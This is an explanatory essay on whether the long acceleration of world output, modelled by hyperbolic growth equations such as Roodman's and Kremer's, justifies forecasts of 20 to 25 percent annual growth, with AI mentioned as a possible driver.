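# Does the long history of accelerating growth justify expecting growth of 20 to 25 percent a year?

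## What would growth of 20 to 25 percent a year mean?

The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year. Ten thousand years ago, output took roughly three thousand years to double, and growth has sped up since then, with interruptions. Some researchers extrapolate that acceleration and project growth of 20 percent a year or more before 2100, in some versions within a few decades. Many economists doubt this. They expect steady growth or a slowdown, because the richest countries have grown at a steady pace for the past century or so. The two groups disagree about which period is the better guide and whether anything could make growth accelerate again.

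### Output and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) defines it equivalently as the number of people multiplied by their average income. GWP can therefore double because the population doubles or because average income does. Average income can rise because people make more things or more valuable ones, so a better phone counts as growth just as a second phone does.

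The growth rate of world output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. If output grows 3 percent while population grows 1 percent, output per person grows about 2 percent. Population cannot grow by more than a few percent a year, so if output grew 20 percent a year, nearly all of the increase would have to come from output per person.

Growth also compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a total that already includes earlier increases. At a constant growth rate g (written as a decimal, so 0.03 for 3 percent), the total doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

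| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 25 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 265 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

After 25 years, an economy growing at 25 percent a year would be nearly three times as large as the same economy growing at 20 percent, so "20 percent or so" covers very different scenarios.

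Much of a 95-fold rise in output would have to consist of new or better products, as most growth in rich countries already does, rather than 95 times as many cars and loaves of bread. To give a sense of the pace, Davidson applies growth ten times as fast as today's to familiar history. Electrification took 70 years in Britain and the United States, from 1880 to 1950; at ten times the speed it would have taken seven. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk after ten hours of charging. By 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken about four years at the faster pace. Progress could still vary widely between fields, and fundamental physics might advance no faster than it does now, provided that other fields made up the difference.

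### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

The table assumes exponential growth, meaning that the percentage rate and the doubling time stay constant. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time. The argument from history concerns superexponential growth, because its proponents extrapolate the acceleration as well as the level of output.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics for feedback in AI research, but the equations apply to any growing quantity. Write Y for output and suppose that it increases at the rate

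dY/dt = kY^r

where k and r are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, kY^(r−1). If r equals 1, the growth rate is just k, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as a power of output, and growth is hyperbolic.

On a hyperbolic curve, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 2, so that the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, and that growth starts at 3 percent a year. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, and the one after that about 4. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of them fits within about 33 years. Growth passes 20 percent about 28 years after the start, when output is less than seven times its initial level. Values of r closer to 1 only delay the date at which output becomes infinite, which is more than three centuries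 away if r is 1.1 and growth again starts at 3 percent.

Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of growth whose rate rises with the logarithm of the level. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the time for the nth doubling shrinks only roughly as 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. The quantity eventually outgrows every exponential, yet it is finite at every date. So evidence that growth has accelerated is not, by itself, evidence for a curve that reaches infinity.

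In the strict sense, an economic singularity is the date at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. The loose sense is older in public debate. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge took the word from mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity, and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* made it popular. The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses it for a boundary after which growth rises sharply. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) objects that his tests do not distinguish a singularity at a finite date from one that lies infinitely far off. The objection is fair, because in the accelerating case of Nordhaus's model the growth rate rises exponentially without limit but output stays finite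 at every date. That case resembles Ord's example and is not a singularity in the strict sense.

Hardly anyone in this debate expects infinite output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls a strict singularity physically impossible but a strong acceleration possible, and Ord doubts that any researcher in the field believes in literally infinite output. In his view, a hyperbola can describe part of a process well and then fail when some limit takes effect, much as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-shaped curve. The important question is then how high growth gets before that happens. An economy that followed the invented case above for 28 years and then departed from it would reach growth of 20 percent a year without ever coming near a singularity.

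### Where the thresholds come from

"Explosive growth" usually means growth at about ten times today's rate. Authors set different thresholds, mostly because they multiply different growth rates by ten.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or the agricultural revolution. She estimates the growth rate this implies by analogy with the Industrial Revolution, when world growth rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to roughly 1 percent after 1850. The same multiple applied to present growth of 2 to 3 percent gives 20 to 30 percent.

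Davidson's longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), sets the threshold for explosive growth at more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, ten times the 3 percent that the world economy has averaged since 1900. The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu use about 20 percent in their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*. They require at least ten times the annual growth of the past century, sustained for at least a decade, and Clancy's baseline is the 2 percent a year at which American output per person grew. Clancy calculates that ten years at 20 percent would bring as much progress as about 90 years at the old rate.

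In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count growth as explosive only when GWP exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from a record 100 to 60 and it recovered to 90 the next year, that 50 percent growth would not qualify, because output would have to exceed 130.

Other writers often credit Nordhaus with a threshold of 20 percent. His draft of January 2017 defines the singularity as the time when growth crosses 20 percent a year. It also ties the figure to a simulation in which growth passes 20 percent as the share of national income going to the owners of capital passes 80 percent. The abstract of the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), contains no threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites the journal version for the conclusion that 20 percent growth is a hundred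 years or more away, so the published paper probably includes the figure, but the draft is the safer source to cite.

Another argument reaches the same range without multiplying by ten. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that if machines came to do all the essential thinking in the economy, output growth could rise towards the growth rate of computing power, which it puts at 20 to 30 percent a year historically. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models similar rates, with growth of 30 percent a year in one scenario and 18 percent in another.

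Growth of 20 to 25 percent would therefore count as explosive under the definitions used by Clancy and Besiroglu and in Nordhaus's draft, but not under Davidson's. Besiroglu gives explosive growth a 65 percent chance if AI can do most of the work humans now do. Clancy gives it 10 to 20 percent under the same condition, with most of that probability near the low end of the explosive range. Much of the explosive growth Clancy thinks possible would not meet Davidson's definition.

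### The nearest precedents

No large economy has kept up 20 percent for long. China came closest, growing about 9.5 percent a year on average from 1979 to 2018, according to official figures. At that rate output doubles in under eight years and grows almost fortyfold in four decades. At 20 percent the same increase would take 20 years. Besiroglu cites spells of double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a reason not to dismiss very high rates from the outset. Clancy grants that such cases come "within sight" of the levels in dispute, but replies that none of them came from a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy.

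More fundamentally, these countries grew fast because they started far behind. A poor country can buy machines already designed elsewhere, copy methods that foreign firms have tested, and move its workers from farms into factories. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it slows as the gap closes. Countries at the frontier, where technology is most advanced, must invent what they adopt next, and their output per person has grown at only about 2 percent a year.

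Catch-up can raise world income only so far. Average world income is very roughly a quarter of American income, adjusted for differences in prices. If every country reached the American level, output per person would rise about fourfold, which would take less than eight years at 20 percent a year. After that, new technology would have to raise the American level itself by 20 percent a year. The East Asian record shows that factories, roads and workforces can expand at around 10 percent a year for decades, but it offers little evidence on whether invention can go ten times as fast as it does now.

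### Two trends that conflict

Output per person in the United States, which Davidson uses to represent the economic frontier, has grown at about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, with the Great Depression as the one real exception. Growth has been less steady in England and in western Europe as a whole. If the US trend continues, output per person at the frontier would still be growing at about 2 percent a year in 2100, and world output would be growing slightly faster because of population growth and catch-up by poorer countries.

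The other fact is that GWP growth has accelerated over ten thousand years. In the series Davidson uses, growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If this pattern continues, growth will rise tenfold again, to 30 percent, within decades. One curve fitted to the data goes to infinity in the 2040s.

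The two series differ partly because one tracks income per person in the leading countries and the other tracks total world output, which also rises with population. But the conflict remains even for output per person, which also accelerated over the long run, in the United States, England and France as well as worldwide, and then stopped accelerating in the leading countries around 1900.

On these two trends alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. He leans towards the steady trend for the near future, because its figures are more recent and better, and gives the long acceleration more weight the further ahead he looks. This weighting is sensible, but it depends on the ancient figures being good enough to extrapolate from, and it does not explain why the acceleration stopped.

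## How does extending the historical trend lead to a singularity?

Forecasting from the long acceleration requires an equation for how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The usual choice is a hyperbolic equation, which fits estimates of output over ten thousand years fairly well. Extended forward, it gives infinite growth within a lifetime, and growth reaches 20 percent a year only a few years before that.

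### From a growth rate to a date

Write y for output and g for its growth rate. The hyperbolic equation from the previous section then becomes

g = s·y^B

where the constants s and B stand for the earlier k and r − 1, and B is greater than 0. B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

Because output grows at the rate g, the quantity y^B grows at the rate B·g. The growth rate is just y^B times a constant, so it too grows at the rate B·g:

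dg/dt = B·g²

The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, is easier to follow. It is about 33 when growth is 3 percent and 5 when growth is 20 percent. Its rate of change is −(1/g²)·dg/dt, which simplifies to

d(1/g)/dt = −B

So 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year. The time growth needs to rise from g0 to g1 is therefore

(1/g0 − 1/g1)/B years

and growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, after 1/(B·g0) years. Anything that falls towards zero in a straight line gets there on a definite date, which is why the equation predicts a singularity at all.

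*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. The table applies that value to starting growth rates of 3 percent, which is the world economy's actual rate, and 7 percent, which is roughly the rate Roodman's fitted curve implies for an economy the size of the world's in 2019.

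| Growth rate reached | Years from a start at 3% | Years from a start at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 8 |
| 20% | 52 | 17 |
| 25% | 53 | 19 |
| 30% | 55 | 20 |
| Infinite | 61 | 26 |

These rates are continuous, so growth compounds at every instant. A continuous rate of 20 percent raises output by 22 percent over a year. At 3 percent, the difference between the continuous rate and the yearly increase is negligible.

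On this curve, forecasting 20 to 25 percent growth is almost the same as forecasting the singularity. The singularity is nine years away when growth reaches 20 percent and seven years away when it reaches 25 percent, and growth rises from 20 to 25 percent in less than two years. An economy that grew at a steady 20 percent for a few decades would no longer be following the curve. Hardly anyone believes in the curve's last years, so a forecast of 20 to 25 percent relies on the stretch just before the curve has to fail. For growth to rise along the curve from 3 to 20 percent, output would also have to reach about 31 times its initial level.

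The date depends heavily on how fast the economy is growing now, because small growth rates have large reciprocals. With the same equation and the same B, growth takes 82 years to reach 20 percent if it starts at 2 percent, 52 years if it starts at 3 percent, 36 years if it starts at 4 percent and 17 years if it starts at 7 percent.

### The population formula of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three researchers at the University of Illinois, fitted this kind of curve to human population in an article in *Science* in November 1960. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the literature, covering the years from the start of the Common Era to 1958. The curve they obtained was

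N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent corresponds to 1/B, so B is very close to 1, and population growth was roughly proportional to population. When t reaches 2026.87 the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. That decimal falls on Friday 13 November 2026. The estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the exact day as a joke.

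The three researchers also checked whether earlier data would have given a similar date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. Forecasts made this way would therefore have converged on that date over the thousand years before they published.

The day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's data.

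| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

For more than three decades the forecast looked, if anything, too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found population ahead of the formula even in 1994, halfway between publication and the predicted date. Population fell below the formula at about that time, and *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog's comparison of the formula with the data, finds that the two visibly diverged from around 2000.

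Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, when the formula gave only 1.7 percent. It then declined while the formula's rate kept climbing, and it fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, much earlier than the population level fell below the formula. By then the population was so far above the formula that it stayed above it for about another twenty years. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay on why the acceleration ended, dates the end of hyperbolic population growth to 1961, which is too early whether judged by growth rate or by level.

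A hyperbola can therefore closely fit the level of a series long after its growth has stopped accelerating. This matters for world output because the usual evidence that it follows a hyperbola is also a close fit to the level of output.

### From population to output

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted population as a function of time, with a doomsday date as one of the parameters to estimate. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer instead regressed the growth rate of population on its size, using estimates that went back a million years, to test a theory in which more people produce more ideas. His regression includes no date and tests only whether population grew faster in periods that began with more people, so any singularity follows from the estimated relationship between size and growth.

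Kremer's regressions on data up to 1960 gave estimates of B close to 1, the value in the 1960 formula. One was 1.22, with a standard error (a measure of statistical imprecision) of 0.11, and another was 1.03. Roodman objects that Kremer's method adds a separate random error to each observation and ignores how a shock in one century changes growth in all the later ones. When he tried the method on simulated histories with a known B, its estimates were nearly three times as scattered as those from his own method.

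For output, the estimates of B cluster around one half. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) offers one possible explanation, finding that world output grew in proportion to the square of population between 1 CE and 1973. If population follows a hyperbola with B equal to 1, it is proportional to one over the time left until the singularity. Its square is then proportional to one over the square of that time, which is a hyperbola with B equal to one half. The reported fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.998, but two series that both rise steeply for two thousand years will nearly always fit each other well. Ending the data in 1973 also leaves out most of the period in which the pattern broke down.

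AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reaches a similar range using different output estimates. Under exponential growth, an economy twice as large adds twice as much output each year. AI Impacts found that an economy twice as large instead adds between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75 times as much, or roughly 2.8 to 3.4 times. That puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. AI Impacts calculates that the output of an economy starting at 1 percent annual growth would then become infinite in about 200 years, which matches the formula 1/(B·g0) with B = 0.5.

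The singularity date from such a fit varies widely with the period used. AI Impacts gets a date between 1700 and 2000 by extrapolating from the years 1 to 500 CE, around 2100 from the next five centuries, and in the late twentieth century from the years 1300 to 1950. Some of these dates passed long ago. AI Impacts concludes that growth has fallen well behind the trend and that it is unclear how much weight the trend deserves, though the record is consistent with extreme increases in growth.

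Physicists have also estimated dates for a singularity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) combined population with economic and financial series and estimated 2052, give or take ten years. *Human wealth evolution* (Sibani and Rasmussen, 2020) fitted curves to about eight centuries of output per person in three countries. The curves become infinite in 2023 for Sweden, 2026 for the United Kingdom and 2045 for France. British data up to 1750 already gave roughly the same date as the full series, while the French and Swedish dates stabilized only once the data included years after 1950. Swedish income did not surge toward infinity in 2023. As in the Charlemagne and Napoleon examples, a date that changes little as data are added shows that past growth followed the curve closely, but the forecast can still fail if the process changes.

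### Roodman's stochastic model

A fitted curve gives a single path and a single date. Roodman wanted probabilities, so he built a stochastic model, one in which chance affects output at every moment. It takes the form

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the hyperbolic equation. The second allows for a small constant rate of loss, as tools wear out or people forget skills. In the last term, dW is a random shock in each instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square-root form because it gives an exact formula for the probability of every level of output at every later date. He admits that this choice may make the model misjudge how much chance there has been in economic history.

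Shocks have lasting effects in this model. If a plague cuts output in one century, the economy starts the next century smaller and grows more slowly, and the delay compounds. A lucky invention has the opposite effect. Roodman generated alternative histories starting from the output of 10,000 BCE, changing only the random shocks. In a sample of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

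Roodman's preferred data have only 35 observations, running from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart, but the model can handle uneven gaps. He had figures going back a million years but left out the time before humans had language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. After 1950 he used one figure per decade, because annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which biases B downwards. He gave the ancient observations, which are much less certain, about a third of the weight of the modern ones.

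The fitted value of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

Starting from the output of 2019, Roodman's model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, although he had hoped that including chance would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. That date is the median of the model's random paths, though other writers often treat it as the date given by a smooth curve. Without chance, the same constants give about 2045. The choice of data changes the median more than chance does. The median is 2073 with annual figures after 1950, 2060 with those figures and the earlier prehistory, and 2041 with that prehistory and figures by decade.

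Roodman's model predicts explosive growth slightly before the singularity. Davidson reports that the model's median for the first year of growth above 30 percent is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Ranges like this understate the real uncertainty because Roodman's simulations allow for luck and for imprecise estimates of the constants, but assume that the equation itself is correct.

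### Actual growth is less than half the fitted rate

The model behind the forecast already overestimates present growth. Putting 2019 output into the fitted equation gives a growth rate of about 7 percent, but output in Roodman's own series grew 2.9 percent that year.

The error arises because the model's only information about the present is the level of output. Recent growth doesn't affect its projections, so a simulation that starts in 2019 begins with growth of around 7 percent, plus or minus random variation. The median date of 2043 for growth of 30 percent already includes that initial jump.

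The table repeats this calculation for earlier decades to show how the gap developed. The middle column gives the growth rate that the fitted equation implies, given output at the start of each period, and the last column gives average growth in Roodman's data.

| Period | Rate implied by the curve | Actual average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
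| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

In the 1960s the world economy grew more than twice as fast as the curve implied. Growth then slowed while the curve's rate kept rising, and the two crossed around 1980. The curve still matches the level of output because the early surplus offset the later shortfall. Between 1960 and the mid-1990s, population growth likewise exceeded the formula's rate and then peaked, but the level of population still appeared to fit for a long time afterward. If economic growth stays at 3 percent, the gap between actual and implied growth will widen, because the equation implies faster growth as output rises.

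An obvious correction is to start from the actual growth rate, 3 percent in 2026. With B still at 0.55, growth then reaches 20 percent in the late 2070s and output becomes infinite in the late 2080s, some forty years after Roodman's median date. In the fitted equation, however, growth is 3 percent when output is about $15 trillion, a level the world passed in 1972. The corrected forecast is better than the unadjusted one, but it makes the rather odd assumption that something cut the constant s by more than half and that growth will from now on respond to the size of the economy as strongly as it ever did.

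Growth has shown no sign of that response over the past half-century. Output is about five times what it was in 1972. With a B of 0.55, that increase should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.4, but the growth rate has drifted down instead. If we estimated B from those decades alone, it would be zero or slightly negative, and there would be no singularity at any date. The argument for the repaired forecast is that fifty years is a small part of a twelve-thousand-year series, and that the acceleration has paused before.

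The AI researcher Paul Christiano extends the trend in *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay on how long the economy has taken to double. By his figures, the doubling that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years, the one that ended in 1860 took a hundred, and the one that ended in 1975 took fifteen. The next took twenty years, and the one after that was slower still. He regards this as one of several slowdowns in history and expects doubling times to shorten again, from twenty years to ten, then five, then two. In his example, the ten-year doubling begins in 2025, though he says he has little idea whether the real date is 2025, 2045 or 2075. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year, so for the 2025 date to be right, the world economy would have to be growing more than twice as fast as it is now.

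A reader commenting on the essay used the same kind of data to argue the opposite. World growth was about 6 percent in 1965 and about 3.5 percent after output had doubled three more times. Apart from brief fluctuations, the commenter could find no earlier case in which output had doubled three times without growth rising, and suggested that the fastest growth may already be in the past. This is a strong point because the present pause is unusual when measured in doublings, Christiano's preferred measure, even if it looks short in years.

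### Roodman's doubts

Roodman offers the 2047 date as an exercise, not a prediction. He calls the exercise an outside view, meaning a forecast from the general pattern of the past that ignores what is particular about the present. To see what each view misses, he compared it with an inside view in which population growth fades, poor countries finish catching up and world growth settles at 2.5 percent a year or less. He writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that he doubts all this work gave him much insight.

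Some of his doubts concern how well the model fits the data. If the model were right, observations should fall above and below its central forecast without any pattern, but they were consistently above it around the industrial revolution and have been consistently below it since 1990. When extended back a million years, the model gives a 98 percent chance that early humans' growth would never take off, which suggests to him that the model is missing something important.

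Roodman's model fits output per person worst. When it is fitted to that series, for the world or for France (which he uses to represent the economic frontier), the median explosion in the histories it generates comes before 6600 BCE. Output per person hardly rose for thousands of years and then rose sharply within a few centuries, and no single equation of this form can reproduce both. Roodman warns that the model suits total output better, because people invest output, not output per person. But growth of 20 percent a year would have to come almost entirely from output per person, where the model has the least support.

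Roodman also takes the infinity, much as Johansen and Sornette do, as a sign that the model has gone beyond the conditions in which it works. He points out that the model ignores the time new methods take to spread, since in its equation every improvement raises output everywhere at once. It also holds saving and investment rates constant, although people change them when circumstances change. And it leaves out the energy and natural resources on which the economy depends. When Roodman added to a related model a stock of resources that sunlight slowly renews and production uses up, the explosion began about a thousand years sooner, but it then exhausted the resources and output fell to zero.

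None of these omissions does much to rule out 20 percent growth. Roodman says that delays in the spread of ideas prevent infinite output, but output could still become enormous. The resource simulation shows that a boom may end in collapse, though he hopes it is unrealistic. He takes the infinities as evidence that the world economy is unstable and could grow or shrink sharply, with AI the most likely cause of another explosion. The model's failure to match recent growth casts more doubt on the dates it predicts, because the data are best for recent years. Roodman accepts that growth over the past fifty years has been slower and steadier than the model implies, and says it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of about a century.

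## Why would growth speed up as the economy grows, and why did it stop?

The hyperbolic equation describes a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy, but it does not explain why. The usual explanation is a feedback loop: people have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke in rich countries in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. It is less clear whether that was enough to end the acceleration, because the number of people doing research kept rising.

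### Why ideas give increasing returns

Only one factory can use a particular lathe at a time, but every factory can use its design, which is why economists call ideas non-rival. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer's point that inventing something costs the same however many people later use it. A larger population therefore gets more use out of each invention, and it also has more people who might come up with the next one.

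Davidson imagines a country that doubles its workers and machines while its technology stays the same. It could copy every factory using the existing designs, so output would double. If it also doubled its level of technology, so that each factory made twice as much with the same workers and machines, output would quadruple. Economists say there are increasing returns to scale when doubling every input, here including technology, more than doubles output.

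The amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less output than the last. If output rises with the two-thirds power of population, twice as many people produce only 59 percent more. But twice as many people with twice the technology produce about 3.2 times as much, so returns to people and technology together are increasing even when land is fixed.

Increasing returns speed up growth only if the inputs are accumulable, meaning they increase when output does. Machines always have been, since part of each year's output goes into making them. People were too, as long as food was scarce. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the central claim of Malthusian theory: before industry, better technology raised incomes only for a time and eventually produced a larger population that was not much richer. A village that learned to irrigate its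 fields would have better harvests, and more of its children would survive. After a few generations it would be about as poor as before, but it would have more people who might think of the next improvement, so that improvement would tend to come sooner.

### Kremer's model

Kremer expresses the loop in two equations and one assumption. In slightly different notation from his, the first equation is

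Y = A·p^α·W^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and W is the fixed amount of land. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to population. The second equation describes invention:

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·p^λ

Here δ measures how inventive each person is. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. A lower λ means they partly duplicate each other's work, and a higher one means they help each other. The constant φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of people raise technology by a fixed percentage each year. If φ is 0, they add a fixed amount each year, and if φ is negative, the amount shrinks as technology advances, because the easier discoveries came first.

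The assumption is Malthus's. Income per person always returns to the same level, so population is proportional to output. With land fixed, income per person is proportional to A·p^(α−1), and it can stay constant only if A is proportional to p^(1−α). Population then grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two thirds. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·A^(φ−1)·p^λ. Replacing A with p^(1−α) then gives

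growth rate of population ∝ p^(λ − (1−φ)(1−α))

The exponent is the B of the hyperbolic equation. Growth accelerates if it is positive, which for φ below 1 means

α > 1 − λ/(1−φ)

| φ | λ | α must exceed | B if α = 2/3 | B if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (any α will do) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | (any α will do) | 1 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −2.1 | 1 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

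Kremer's simplest version sets φ and λ to 1, which makes the population's growth rate proportional to its size. He estimates φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 by assuming that the same constants explain both the ancient and modern records. In the ancient record, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. For the modern record, he assumes that productivity grows 2 percent a year and population 1 percent.

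If φ is −2.1, ideas get harder to find so quickly that research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent for every 1 percent rise in technology. The loop then accelerates only if α is above about two thirds. For a farming society, Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of land's share of output, which would put α just short of the threshold. If the economy also uses machines, α should cover everything that grows along with output. In Kremer's example, land's share is then a tenth, so α is 0.9 and growth accelerates strongly. An α of about 0.85 would reproduce the B of 0.55 that Roodman estimated for world output. So the loop can explain the historical acceleration even if ideas were getting harder to find this fast, but only if land's share was well below a third.

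The population record alone cannot show that having more people caused the acceleration. Existing technology might have sped up further advances, with the number of inventors making no difference. Kremer calculates that this explanation would fit the same record if λ were 0 and φ were about 4. He rejects it because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War. With φ at 4, that doubling should have made technology advance eight times as fast, but no such speedup occurred.

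China and India raise a different doubt, because they had very large populations but low research output. Kremer suggests that poor people may have less chance to invent, so a populous country can still produce few ideas. He also points out that ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, and it had access to technology invented by at least as many people. Comparing countries that trade and copy from each other is therefore a weak test of the loop, and a proper test needs places that ideas could not reach.

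### Five isolated regions

Rising seas created such places around 10,000 BCE, when the ice sheets melted and water covered the land bridges. This almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island. They remained apart until about 1500. If all five regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest began with the most people and should have advanced the furthest.

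The order of technological development across regions in 1500 matched the prediction of Kremer's model. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off.

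| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120. That is decent evidence for so simple a test, but it comes from a single ranking of five places. Kremer also had no population counts for 10,000 BCE, so he ranked the regions by land area. Larger landmasses differ in other ways that could have helped. For example, they tend to have more species. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals that people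 could domesticate than Australia had, which alone might explain why Australians did not take up farming sooner. A ranking by area therefore cannot separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of better crops and livestock.

Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. It predicts about a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. It matches the Old World's density only if population growth responds to population more than six times as strongly as in his regressions on world data. He attributes the gaps partly to poor population estimates for 10,000 BCE and to counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World, even though few ideas crossed the Sahara.

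Tasmania's history suggests that small populations may fall behind by losing techniques as well as by inventing fewer. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. A small group can lose a technique when the few people who know it die. Britain and Japan fit the pattern less cleanly. Both fell behind their neighbouring continents after the sea isolated them, and immigrants later brought in more advanced techniques. The case that population size affected technology is fairly good, but the regional evidence cannot establish the values of φ and λ, which determine how strongly growth accelerates.

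### Two dates for the halt

Frontier growth stopped accelerating around 1900, but growth of world output did not peak until the 1960s because poorer countries were still catching up and their populations were still growing quickly. The longer acceleration in world output is therefore not evidence that invention was still speeding up in the 1950s. Slower population growth accounts for about two thirds of the decline in world output growth between the 1960s and the 2010s. Population growth fell from about 2.0 to 1.1 percent a year, while growth of output per person fell from about 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

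### The demographic transition

Kremer's full model drops the assumption that population adjusts at once. Technology in the model advances faster and faster, but population growth has a limit, so population eventually cannot keep up and income per person begins to rise. Kremer then assumes, based on evidence he cites, that people have fewer children above a certain income. For example, parents give up more income to spend time on children when wages rise, or when women's time becomes more valuable relative to men's. In his model, accelerating growth therefore causes this fall in fertility, known as the demographic transition.

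*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) builds a related model that reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise within two centuries. In the rich countries, fertility began to fall around 1880. From then on, as Davidson puts it, more output led to richer people instead of more people. Output still paid for machines, but they could not replace the inventors a larger population would have supplied. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a tractor, which can do the work of many farmhands but cannot invent anything.

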